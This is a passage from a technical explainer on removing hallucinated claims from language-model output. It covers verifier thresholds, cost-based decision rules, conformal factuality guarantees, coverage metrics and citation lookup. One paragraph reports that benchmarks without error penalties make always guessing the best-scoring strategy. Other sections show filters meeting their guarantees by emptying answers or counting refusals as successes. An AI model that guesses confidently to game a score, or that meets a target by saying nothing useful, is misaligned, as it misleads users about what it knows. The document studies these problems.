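| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 27% | 3.9% |
| 0.70 | 1,059 | 1,800 | 31% | 3.6% |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 39% | 3.0% |

A threshold of 0.10 removes 79% of the errors, along with 1.2 supported claims per error. Raising it to 0.50 removes 83 more errors but also another 451 supported claims, or 5.4 for each extra error. Going from 0.50 to 0.90 removes 10.6 supported claims for each extra error. This increase is hard to see in the overall average, which is still only two supported claims removed per error at 0.90.

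Changing the threshold has a limited effect because most scores are close to 0 or 1. The verifier scored 2,050 claims below 0.10, 3,606 at 0.90 or above, and only 1,265 in between. Annotators judged more than half of the claims below 0.10 to be supported, so even a very low threshold removes many supported claims. A filter could catch the 108 errors that scored 0.90 or higher only by deleting from a group of claims that is 97% supported.

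These counts are approximate. To compare the claims with the annotators' spans, Mulakkayala and colleagues had to find each claim's position in the original text, and they left out 1,005 claims that they couldn't locate. They counted a claim as an error if any part of it overlapped a marked span. Some of the "supported" claims may also be hallucinations that the annotators missed.

The claims also came only from answers that another detector had flagged, so errors were much more common than they would be in unscreened text. Annotators had found hallucinations in 81% of these answers, compared with 35% of the whole test set.

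### When errors are rare

If a share *h* of the statements in a text are hallucinations, and the verifier has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

supported statements removed per error removed = (1 − h) × f / (h × r)

At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier's recall was 86% and its false-alarm rate was 27%. Suppose it had the same rates on a text in which 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, a rate researchers have measured in AI-written clinical notes. Out of 10,000 sentences, 147 would be hallucinated. The filter would remove 126 of these along with about 2,670 supported sentences, or 21 supported sentences for each error removed. The error rate would fall from 1.47% to 0.29%, but the text would lose more than a quarter of its sentences.

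Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would barely help, since the filter would still remove 16 supported sentences per error. Removing at most one supported sentence per error at the same recall would require a verifier with a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%.

This is not a prediction for clinical notes, because the verifier's rates were measured on claims rather than sentences, and on answers by 2023 models to quite different tasks. But the many errors in the test answers probably don't fully explain the high false-alarm rate. In the flagged answers that annotators had marked as clean, deleting every flagged claim still removed a quarter of the text.

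### Weighing a false claim against a missing one

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being supported. Keeping it brings a benefit *v* if it is true and does harm *c* if it is false, and deleting it brings neither. The expected value of keeping it is

p × v − (1 − p) × c

The filter should keep the claim if this is above zero, which means

p > c / (c + v)

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if the harm is three times the good, and to 0.9 if it is nine times the good.

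Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide when a test result justifies treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, if leaving a false claim in the text is four times as bad as deleting a true one, a filter should delete any claim with at least a 20% chance of being false.

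#### Why the raw score won't do

The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 80% of claims given a probability of 0.8 are supported. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that their scores are not calibrated, and their counts show how large the miscalibration is. The last column of this table gives the ratio of harm to benefit (*c*/*v*) above which deleting a group of claims is worthwhile.

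| Support score | Claims | Actually supported | Delete if a false claim is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 2,050 | 54% | 1.2 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 534 | 84% | 5.4 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 731 | 91% | 10.6 |
| 0.90 or above | 3,606 | 97% | 32 |

If someone considers a false claim three times as bad as a missing true one, the filter should keep only claims that are at least 75% likely to be supported. Applying a threshold of 0.75 to the raw scores would delete hundreds of claims that are at least 84% likely to be supported. The filter should instead delete only the claims that score below 0.10.

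Vickers and colleagues compare tests and prediction models by their *net benefit*, using the same ratio of harms for all of them. The same method can compare filters that delete claims below different scores. For each filter,

net benefit = (errors removed − supported claims removed × v/c) / all claims

Vickers and colleagues also compare each test or model with treating everyone and treating no one, which for a filter means deleting everything and deleting nothing. If a false claim is ten times as bad as a missing true one, a threshold of 0.50 has the same net benefit as removing 880 errors without deleting any true claims. Deleting all 6,921 claims is equivalent to removing 635. If the two mistakes are equally bad, every threshold in the first table has a negative net benefit, so it would be better not to filter.

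#### Why an allergy and a pleasantry need different thresholds

The values of *c* and *v* also differ from claim to claim. The table below shows two claims from the earlier clinical note, plus a piece of small talk. The values are invented, and the support scores are treated as calibrated probabilities.

| Claim | Benefit if true | Harm if false | Keep if above | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
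| Reports penicillin allergy | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.43 | Keep |
| Lisinopril replaced with losartan 50 mg | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Flag |
| Looking forward to a holiday | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Flag |

The allergy has a low threshold because leaving out a real allergy could lead to a dangerous prescription, while recording a false one usually means only that the patient gets a different antibiotic. The small talk has a higher threshold because it is almost useless even when true. No single threshold produces all three decisions, because one low enough to keep the allergy would also keep the wrong dose and the holiday.

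A claim's subject isn't enough to set its threshold. "No known allergies" is also about allergies, but it needs a high threshold because it could do great harm if false. A filter would therefore have to estimate each claim's consequences as well as its support, and that estimate could be wrong too.

The same threshold can be stricter on one task than on another. At a threshold of 0.50, Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier flagged 50% of the claims in answers to questions but 34% of those in summaries. The median score was 0.56 for the answers and 0.97 for the summaries.

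The same rule can apply when a model decides whether to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose instructing the model in tests to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the model's confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. Most existing tests have no penalty for mistakes, which is equivalent to *t* = 0, so a model scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

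Stating the target in the prompt lets it vary between requests. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier training methods that rewarded correct answers and penalised errors gave models a fixed risk tolerance. The paper's method trains a model to adjust its decision to the stated target. A filter can adjust to a new target without retraining, because it only has to compare the same score with a different threshold.

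### Screening whole answers first

In Mulakkayala and colleagues' two-stage pipeline, the detector flagged 78% of the faulty answers and 10% of the clean ones, and the verifier checked only the flagged answers.

A deletion filter built this way removes a claim only if both stages flag it, so their recall rates multiply. If the answers that the detector missed contained as many errors each as those it caught, the whole system would catch

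0.785 × 0.858 ≈ 67%

of all errors. Raising the verifier's threshold can't recover errors in answers that never reach it. The false-alarm rates multiply too. If the verifier wrongly flags 27% of the supported claims in clean answers, the system removes only about 2.7% of them, because nine in ten clean answers skip the verifier.

Screening is therefore most useful when errors are rare and concentrated in a few texts. Suppose 1,000 notes, each 20 sentences long, contain a total of 294 hallucinated sentences (again 1.47%), all in 150 of the notes. With the rates above, the two designs would give these results.

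| Filter | Errors removed | Supported sentences removed | Supported sentences per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 252 | 5,341 | 21 |
| Detector, then verifier | 198 | 1,037 | 5 |

The two-stage filter misses 54 more errors but keeps about 4,300 more supported sentences. If every note contained one or two errors, the detector would have few clean notes to exclude, and screening would help much less. The detector's rates may also overstate its accuracy, because Mulakkayala and colleagues used the best of five training runs. The detector outputs only yes or no, so a developer couldn't adjust its threshold.

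### Measures that count missing content

A filter can improve its precision score simply by deleting more. *F1@K*, a measure that the developers of SAFE introduced in 2024, limits this by also requiring a certain number of supported claims. If an answer contains *S* supported claims out of *N*, then

precision = S / N

recall@K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

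An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Song and colleagues adopted the measure for VeriScore. For each type of prompt, they set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they tested. In this invented example, *K* is 20.

| Version | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall@K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 24 | 6 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
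| After a mild filter | 22 | 2 | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| After a strict filter | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 67% |

F1@K correctly penalises the strict filter, but it counts how many supported claims remain without considering which ones. The draft could lose any four of its supported claims without losing recall, even if one of them was the allergy. *K* also has little to do with what a particular question needs. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed *K* can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones. If *K* is a median across models, it also changes when someone adds a model that writes longer answers to the comparison.

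The measure remained in use because it doesn't need a list of the facts an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it on the grounds that nobody can define a complete list for an open question.

#### Recall against a list of facts

Newer measures build such a list anyway and calculate what share of it the answer covers. Liu and colleagues did this for 1,096 prompts. For the 447 prompts that were questions from Reddit, they extracted the facts from highly rated human answers. For the rest, they combined the facts from four language models' answers and kept those that a web search supported.

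Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Its answer was that English was widely spoken but the country had no official language at the federal level. This answer had 100% precision but only 34% recall, because it gave no reason. A strict filter could easily produce a similar answer by deleting every explanation that was hard to verify.

Across all prompts, GPT-4o had the highest recall, at 52%, with a precision of 83%. On the Reddit questions, its recall was only 17%. An answer with low recall can still be good, because the Reddit lists combine facts from several people's answers, and few readers would want all of them. GPT-4o's overall recall is probably overestimated, because its own answers supplied some of the facts on the lists for the other prompts.

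Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, instead take the facts from a set of background texts. Their score is

covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

The method also lists the missing facts, so a developer could run it before and after filtering to see what the filter removed. The simplest version, which asks a language model to list the covered and missing facts directly, was fully correct on 44 of 50 samples the researchers checked by hand. A question-and-answer version was correct on 33, and one that compared individual claims was correct on 24. The scores depend on how finely a method divides the facts. The same model's answers averaged 0.83 with the direct method and 0.71 with the question-based one.

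#### Giving important facts more weight

A plain share still treats an allergy and a holiday as equal. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They combine the ratings into a weight and calculate

weighted recall = total weight of covered facts / total weight of all facts

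Suppose a source contains four facts with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 0.5. If a filter removes any one of them, plain recall is 75%. Weighted recall is 64% if the filter removes one of the heaviest facts and 91% if it removes the lightest. In tests by Jafari and colleagues, models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. They conclude that models generally do better on precision than on recall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was an exception on LongFact, with a precision of 29% and a recall of 44%.

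Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, weigh missing facts against false ones in a single score. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, with about 15 checks for each answer. An answer earns 1 point for meeting a check, 0.5 for partly meeting it, 0 for missing it and −2 for contradicting it. The score for a group of checks is

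(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The overall score weights facts that a correct answer must contain at 60%, valuable facts at 30% and background at 10%. With a penalty of 2 and a reward of 1, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.67. The best threshold for this score is slightly higher, at up to 0.75, because contradictions also increase the score's denominator.

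Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer, 2.6%, but missed 38.6% and scored 53.1%. Deletion can't supply missing facts and may remove correct ones. Suppose Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier filtered Gemini's answers, removing 86% of the contradictions and 27% of the correct content. If all checks had equal weight, the score would fall from about 51% to 43%.

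GAMUT can't replace a precision measure, because an invented detail lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the checks. None of these scores measures whether the reader knows that something is missing. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measures this with a *silent omission rate*, the share of answers that lack a critical item and give no sign of it. A filter that left a visible note where it deleted a claim could lower this rate without restoring the claim.

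### A filter that looks citations up

The trade-off is much better when a program can look up a statement instead of judging its meaning. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used the language model DeepSeek V3 to summarise Italian tax-court judgments and list the laws, cases and legal principles the judge relied on. A filter then removed any citation it couldn't find in the judgment.

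Two tax-law experts checked the filter on 50 judgments. The model had listed 264 citations, of which 31 were hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of the hallucinated citations and 7 valid ones. This reduced the share of hallucinated citations from 11.7% to 0.9% and removed only 3% of the valid ones. The filter therefore removed about one valid citation for every four errors, while Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier removed six supported claims for every four errors at a threshold of 0.50.

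For laws, cases and administrative documents, the filter tries three kinds of match and accepts a citation if any of them succeeds:

1. It searches the judgment for the text of the citation, ignoring capital letters, spaces and punctuation.
2. A program called Linkoln converts the citation into a standard identifier, and the filter looks for the same identifier among the judgment's own citations.
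3. The filter looks for the document's number in the judgment, with the year within 100 characters of it.

These checks work well because a citation has few possible forms and the judgment contains all the evidence needed to check it. If a case number isn't in the judgment, the judge didn't cite it. But a claim such as "stopped smoking in 2019" can be supported by text that uses entirely different words, so a verifier has to interpret that text. Piccioli and colleagues didn't filter the free-text parts of their summaries because that would have required a second language model, which could also hallucinate.

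Legal principles were harder to filter because they have no number or year. They made up only 29 of the 264 citations but 20 of the 31 hallucinations. The experts compiled a list of 182 accepted principles with their usual variations, and the filter kept a principle only if it was on the list and its text appeared in the judgment. This removed all 20 hallucinations, but in 12 of them the model had taken a concept that was in the judgment and wrongly called it a principle, so part of the improvement came from correcting labels rather than removing invented content.

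Among the other citations, the filter caught 9 of 11 hallucinations. The two it missed were invented cases that named the wrong court but whose number and year happened to match figures in the judgment. Requiring the court to match as well might have caught them, but would probably also have removed valid citations that abbreviated the court's name.

Even at the 1.47% error rate used earlier, a filter with the same overall recall and false-alarm rate would remove only about two valid citations per error, compared with 21 supported sentences for the verifier. This estimate is rough because it rests on 50 judgments and one model. Finding a citation also doesn't confirm what the summary says about it. According to the experts, about one in five of the model's explanations of why the judge had cited a source were wrong, and the lookup couldn't detect those errors.

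## Choosing the threshold with a statistical guarantee

The cost rule in the previous section needs a calibrated probability for each claim, which verifiers rarely supply. *Conformal filtering* works with uncalibrated scores. It uses a set of labelled answers to choose a threshold and guarantees that at least a chosen share of filtered answers, such as 90%, will contain no false claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) developed the method from conformal prediction, an established statistical technique that can attach an error rate to any model's output.

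### The quantile rule

The method needs a calibration set of answers to the same kind of prompt from the same model, with a score and a correct-or-wrong label for every claim. It then takes four steps:

1. For each calibration answer, find the *safe threshold*. This is the lowest threshold such that all remaining claims are correct, both there and at every higher threshold. If scores have two decimal places and the highest-scoring wrong claim has 0.54, the safe threshold is 0.55. An answer without errors is safe at any threshold.
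2. Sort the *n* safe thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of answers with an error, and calculate *k* = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Filter new answers at the *k*th safe threshold, deleting every claim that scores below it.

Suppose nine calibration answers have safe thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. A new answer has five claims, which score 0.97, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50.

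| Error target (α) | k | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5% | 10 | None available | 0 |

For the 5% target, 10 × 0.95 is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine thresholds, so the filter can meet the target only by deleting everything. In general, *n* labelled answers can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 answers and a 1% target at least 99. With exactly that many, the rule picks the highest safe threshold in the set, so one unusual answer determines how much the filter deletes.

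### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration answers and the new answer are *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same pool satisfies this assumption.

Imagine that someone labels the new answer too and works out its safe threshold. There are now ten safe thresholds. If there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. At the 20% target, the filter uses the eighth of the nine calibration thresholds. The new answer's safe threshold is no higher than this exactly when its rank among all ten is 8 or lower, which has a probability of 8/10. In that case the filter is at least as strict as the new answer requires, so every claim it keeps is correct. For any *n*,

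P(no false claim remains) ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The proof does not assume that the scores are accurate. The filter would meet its target even with random scores, but it would have to delete far more. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is not much stricter than its target requires. The upper limit assumes no ties, which they ensure by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

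### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee applies to whole answers. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser version, which guarantees only that a certain share of the claims in an answer will be correct, but it kept little additional text.

This makes the method delete many supported claims from long texts, because a single high-scoring error is enough to raise an answer's safe threshold. In the repair experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the verifier gave scores of 0.90 or more to 108 errors in 916 answers. If each was in a different answer, about 12% of the answers had a safe threshold above 0.90. A filter with a 90% target would then need a threshold above 0.90, where that verifier wrongly deletes at least 39% of the supported claims.

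The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. Suppose 90% of questions are about common topics and 10% are about rare ones. If 95% of the filtered answers on common topics are free of errors but only 45% of those on rare topics are, the filter meets its 90% target. Someone who asks only about rare topics would get errors in 55% of the answers.

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but a developer usually has only one. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and the filter keeps using that threshold. With nine calibration answers and a 20% error target, the true share of error-free answers has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around its average of 80%. With 999 answers, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

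The guarantee depends on how the labels define "correct". Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct and unverifiable ones as wrong. If a language model supplies the labels, the guarantee applies to that model's verdicts, including its mistakes. The guarantee also assumes that the step that joins the remaining claims into prose doesn't add or drop any content.

Finally, an empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A filter that deleted everything would meet any target.

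### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on an early version of GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled each claim themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored claims much as SelfCheckGPT does, with five extra samples and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Task | Error-free answers before | Error-free answers after | Claims removed |
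|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% to 30% | 80% | About half |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | About 10% |

They then split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, the share of error-free answers was very close to the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points, as expected with only 25 calibration answers.

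At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half their claims. A biography of a Colombian high jumper lost all of its claims, and the final text included a suggestion to try a search engine. In a maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of *i* (the square root of −1) and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step and the incorrect total, leaving a partial solution with one power still to work out.

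These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current models make fewer errors and better verifiers exist. The proof holds for any model, although the model affects how much text is left after filtering.

### Different thresholds for different questions

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, addressed both the guarantee that holds only on average over prompts and the loss of text to filtering. Their method sets a threshold that depends on features of the prompt, such as its topic. It uses quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the safe thresholds for each kind of prompt, much as ordinary regression estimates an average. If the features only indicate which group a prompt belongs to, the guarantee holds within each group. No method can give the same guarantee for every individual prompt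 without strong assumptions about the data.

They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, grouped by monthly page views. The test allowed up to three false claims per biography because the scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly. The failure rate varied with the person's popularity when everyone had the same threshold, but stayed close to the target in every group when each had its own, because the filter then kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

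#### A weaker promise for more text

The same researchers also let the guaranteed level vary from answer to answer. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter with a fixed 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer. With a 63% guarantee, nearly all of it survived. Their system learns from separate data which level would let each answer keep at least 70% of its claims, and shows the reader that level. The levels are calibrated, so among answers with a stated level between 70% and 80%, the share without errors is also between 70% and 80%.

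A level of 63% means there is more than a one-in-three chance that the answer contains an unsupported claim, and it doesn't show which one. At such levels, the system is more useful for warning readers about unsupported claims than for removing them.

Better scores let the filter keep more claims with the same guarantee. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores: agreement with other samples, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model gives when asked whether the claim is true. They chose the weights that let the calibrated filter keep the most claims. The table shows results on four sets of medical questions.

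| Score | Promised chance of no error | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other samples | 90% | 24% on average |
| Weighted combination | 90% | 39% on average |
| Weighted combination, adaptive level | 50% to 85% | At least 70% in most answers |

GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and language models had written some of those answers. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the reference answers, which can differ from medical accuracy.

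### Keeping claims with the claims they rest on

Conformal filtering normally treats claims as independent, so it can remove a step that a later step depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 has to find two missing coordinates on a straight line. Its second step works out the slope from one pair of points, and its third step sets this equal to an earlier value for the slope. The ordinary filter deleted the second step and kept the third, so the solution referred to a calculation that was no longer there.

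Their method requires *coherent factuality*, meaning that each claim must follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. It changes the procedure as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists, for each claim, the earlier claims it depends on.
2. At any threshold, the filter keeps a claim only if that claim and everything it depends on pass.
3. The safe threshold of a calibration answer is the lowest one such that, there and at every stricter level, the remaining claims form a correct and complete argument.
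4. The quantile rule then works as before.

The calibration has to account for the dependencies between claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried running the ordinary filter first and then removing any claim whose support had been filtered out. The resulting arguments were coherent, but the filter overshot its target and so deleted more than the user had asked for.

On maths problems, the full method kept close to 80% of claims when 90% of solutions were coherent and correct, and nearly 90% of claims when 85% were. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about 90% of claims while reaching 90% under their looser standard. The ordinary filter missed its targets when Rubin-Toles and colleagues judged its solutions by the stricter standard.

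The extra coherence also helps a model finish the solution. GPT's original solutions had an error rate of 28%. The researchers gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps, with these results.

| Filter's target | Error rate after ordinary filtering | Error rate after coherent filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 17% | 11% |
| 85% | 19% | 14% |

The method needs a sensible map of which claims depend on which others. GPT-4o had trouble producing one for long solutions, and for biographies it produced nonsensical maps with circular dependencies, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another. Clinical notes are somewhere in between, because a change of drug depends on the suspected diagnosis, but an allergy or a smoking history doesn't depend on anything else in the note.

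### Sampling answers that already score well

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) keeps or discards whole answers instead of cutting them up. The system samples 20 complete answers and scores each claim by how likely it is to be right if all the claims before it are. It multiplies the scores within each answer, discards the answers whose product is below a threshold, and picks one of the rest at random. This amounts to sampling from the model on the condition that the answer has a high score.

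Refusal is always one of the options because it is possible that none of the answers will pass. The researchers gave refusal a weight of 10% and the 20 answers a combined weight of 90%. The system therefore refuses 10% of the time if all 20 answers pass, 18% if ten pass, 69% if only one passes, and always if none does.

To calibrate the threshold, they calculate for each calibration prompt the chance that the system would return an answer with an error. This chance can rise briefly as the threshold gets stricter, because a correct answer may drop out before a wrong one. They therefore replace it with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. The system uses the lowest threshold for which

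(sum of these chances + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 covers the worst case for the new prompt. The guarantee again includes refusals, which count as correct.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this with their own version of the 2024 filter, using Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods met their targets. The new method either keeps an answer whole or withholds it, so the usual measure of retention doesn't apply, but the answers it returned contained substantially more claims than the filtered ones. On maths problems, the older filter often left solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. Among the solutions the new method returned, the share that were complete rose as the target became stricter.

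The results for biographies were mixed. At strict targets, a language-model judge rated the biographies that the new system returned higher than those from the older filter. Once refusals were counted, the older filter did better, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above no biography. The biographies that the new system returned were also slightly less likely to be error-free. If a model doesn't know much about someone, choosing among its answers can't add the missing facts.

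### Counting empty and insufficient answers

A filter can have a high success rate, as the guarantee defines it, while returning almost nothing. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed several measures that detect this.

| Measure | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Share of filtered answers with no false claim, counting empty ones as successes |
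| Power | Average share of true claims that survive |
| Non-empty rate | Share of answers that keep at least one claim |
| Non-vacuous factuality | Share of non-empty answers with no false claim |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same share, counting only answers that were sufficient before filtering |

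The first two measures are standard, and the other four are theirs. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 32 of the other 40 contain no error. Its empirical factuality is 92%, which meets a 90% target. But its non-empty rate is 40%, and its non-vacuous factuality is 80%, so one in five of the non-empty answers contains an error.

Sufficient correctness measures a different failure, in which the text left after filtering is true but doesn't answer the question. The conditional version separates failures caused by the filter from those already in the draft.

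Chen and colleagues used 601 biography prompts, more than 12,000 competition maths problems and 10,000 questions from web searches, though most of the experiments used smaller samples. They supplied a reference text with every prompt: a Wikipedia page for the biographies, background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano for the maths problems, and an annotated passage for the search questions. They chose references that contained enough information to answer each prompt, so an empty answer was always a failure. GPT-5 nano also split the answers into claims, labelled them and merged those that remained after filtering. The researchers checked its labels against human ones.

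At strict targets, the filters kept few true claims with any of the scoring methods and increasingly returned empty answers. Conditional sufficient correctness was noticeably higher than the unconditional version on maths and search questions, so some inadequate answers had been inadequate before filtering.

#### When an answer needs several searches

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026), Rehman and Yeh measured this loss in systems that search up to three times, using the results of one search to write the next query. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, each answered 60 questions from three datasets. The researchers repeatedly split each set into 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing.

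Without filtering, 56–76% of responses were fully supported. Filtering at a 95% target raised this to 96–97%, counting empty responses as supported. The table shows what remained after filtering at that target.

| Model and questions | Non-empty responses | Claims kept | Fully supported, among non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 22% | 8% | 91% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 32% | 15% | 93% |
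| Llama, TriviaQA | 51% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, HotpotQA | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 48% | 31% | 95% |

The last column averages the rate over the splits. With all the test responses pooled instead, only about 63% of GPT-4o mini's non-empty responses on Natural Questions were fully supported. On the same questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the non-empty rate from 65% to 10% but raised the figure in the last column only from 70% to 72%, so the stricter filter met its target almost entirely by emptying more responses.

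The experiment's use of 30 calibration examples and a 95% target probably made the losses larger. With these settings, the quantile rule picks the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, which gives a guarantee of 30/31, or 96.8%. The filter was therefore stricter than the user had asked for, and a single bad calibration response could set the threshold.

The score was also weak. It multiplied a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and took the highest result across the documents. A claim with the wrong date can be almost as similar to a document as one with the right date. A verifier that tests whether a document entails the claim should separate true and false claims better and let the filter keep more of the true ones.

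At a 90% target, the filter kept 20% to 60% of the claims, depending on the model and questions. Losing this many claims needn't rule out the method, because the same kind of calibration can also be used to choose which statements in a medical summary a person should check. In that case, a false alarm takes a reviewer's time but removes no text.

### Small verifiers often do as well

The quality of the scores determines how much text survives, and larger models are not always better verifiers. Chen and colleagues scored claims using models with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. Larger Llama models did better, but within the Qwen3 family, the version with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers as well as the one with 32 billion.

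How the verifier was asked for a score mattered more consistently. Asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no. Averaging several judgements and giving the verifier the reference text also helped. Asking it to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not reliably help.

On biographies, a small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference matched or beat the language models. It also needs less computation, though how much less depends on the language model it replaces. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for 2,000 tokens of text, it needs about 1/29 of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, 1/67 of that of Qwen3-8B and 1/300 of that of DeepSeek-R1. They also describe the reduction as more than a hundredfold, which would be true for gpt-oss-20b if five of its judgements were averaged, since that takes five times the computation.

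This fits the earlier finding that a trained 770-million-parameter verifier could match GPT-4. It applies to checking claims against a source that contains the answer, and provides little information about verifiers that have to find the evidence themselves.

### When new answers differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that calibration and test data are exchangeable, an assumption that real use can easily violate. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating filters on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers per task and applying them to answers from Qwen3-4B. Empirical factuality fell below the target, especially at strict levels, and the shortfall was largest on maths. Some entailment scores still met their targets, but only by removing many more true claims, and this result did not carry over in the same way to other models.

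They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims and kept only those it rated as ones it might have produced itself. Empirical factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. This is a severe test, because replacing a quarter of the true claims makes the drafts much worse than those in the calibration set. But a developer could see a similar drop in draft quality if users started asking about subjects on which the model makes more errors.

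The guarantee held again when the calibration set also contained enough planted false claims. With 25% planted errors in the test answers, calibrating with 10% still left factuality far below target, while calibrating with 25% or 50% brought it back up. But the threshold became so strict that many more answers came out empty, because the scores didn't separate the planted errors from true claims and the filter had to remove both.

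A developer can't know the error rate of future drafts, so preparing for a bad case means accepting more deletions in ordinary use. The alternative is to label new examples whenever conditions change. For example, if a hospital replaced the model that drafts its clinical notes, it would need to label a new set of notes before the guarantee applied again.

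## Detecting what a text leaves out

A filter checks only the claims that are in a draft, so it can't detect that one it deleted is missing. In the example note, the filter wrongly removed the mention of the patient's penicillin allergy. If it ran again on the finished note, it would extract six claims, none of them about allergies, and the omission would not change their scores.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar difficulty outside medicine. They planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had language models review the lists. The models caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question an added answer on reading it, but has to think of a missing answer to notice its absence. The detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for added answers and by 9 points for missing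 ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

### Finding deleted lines

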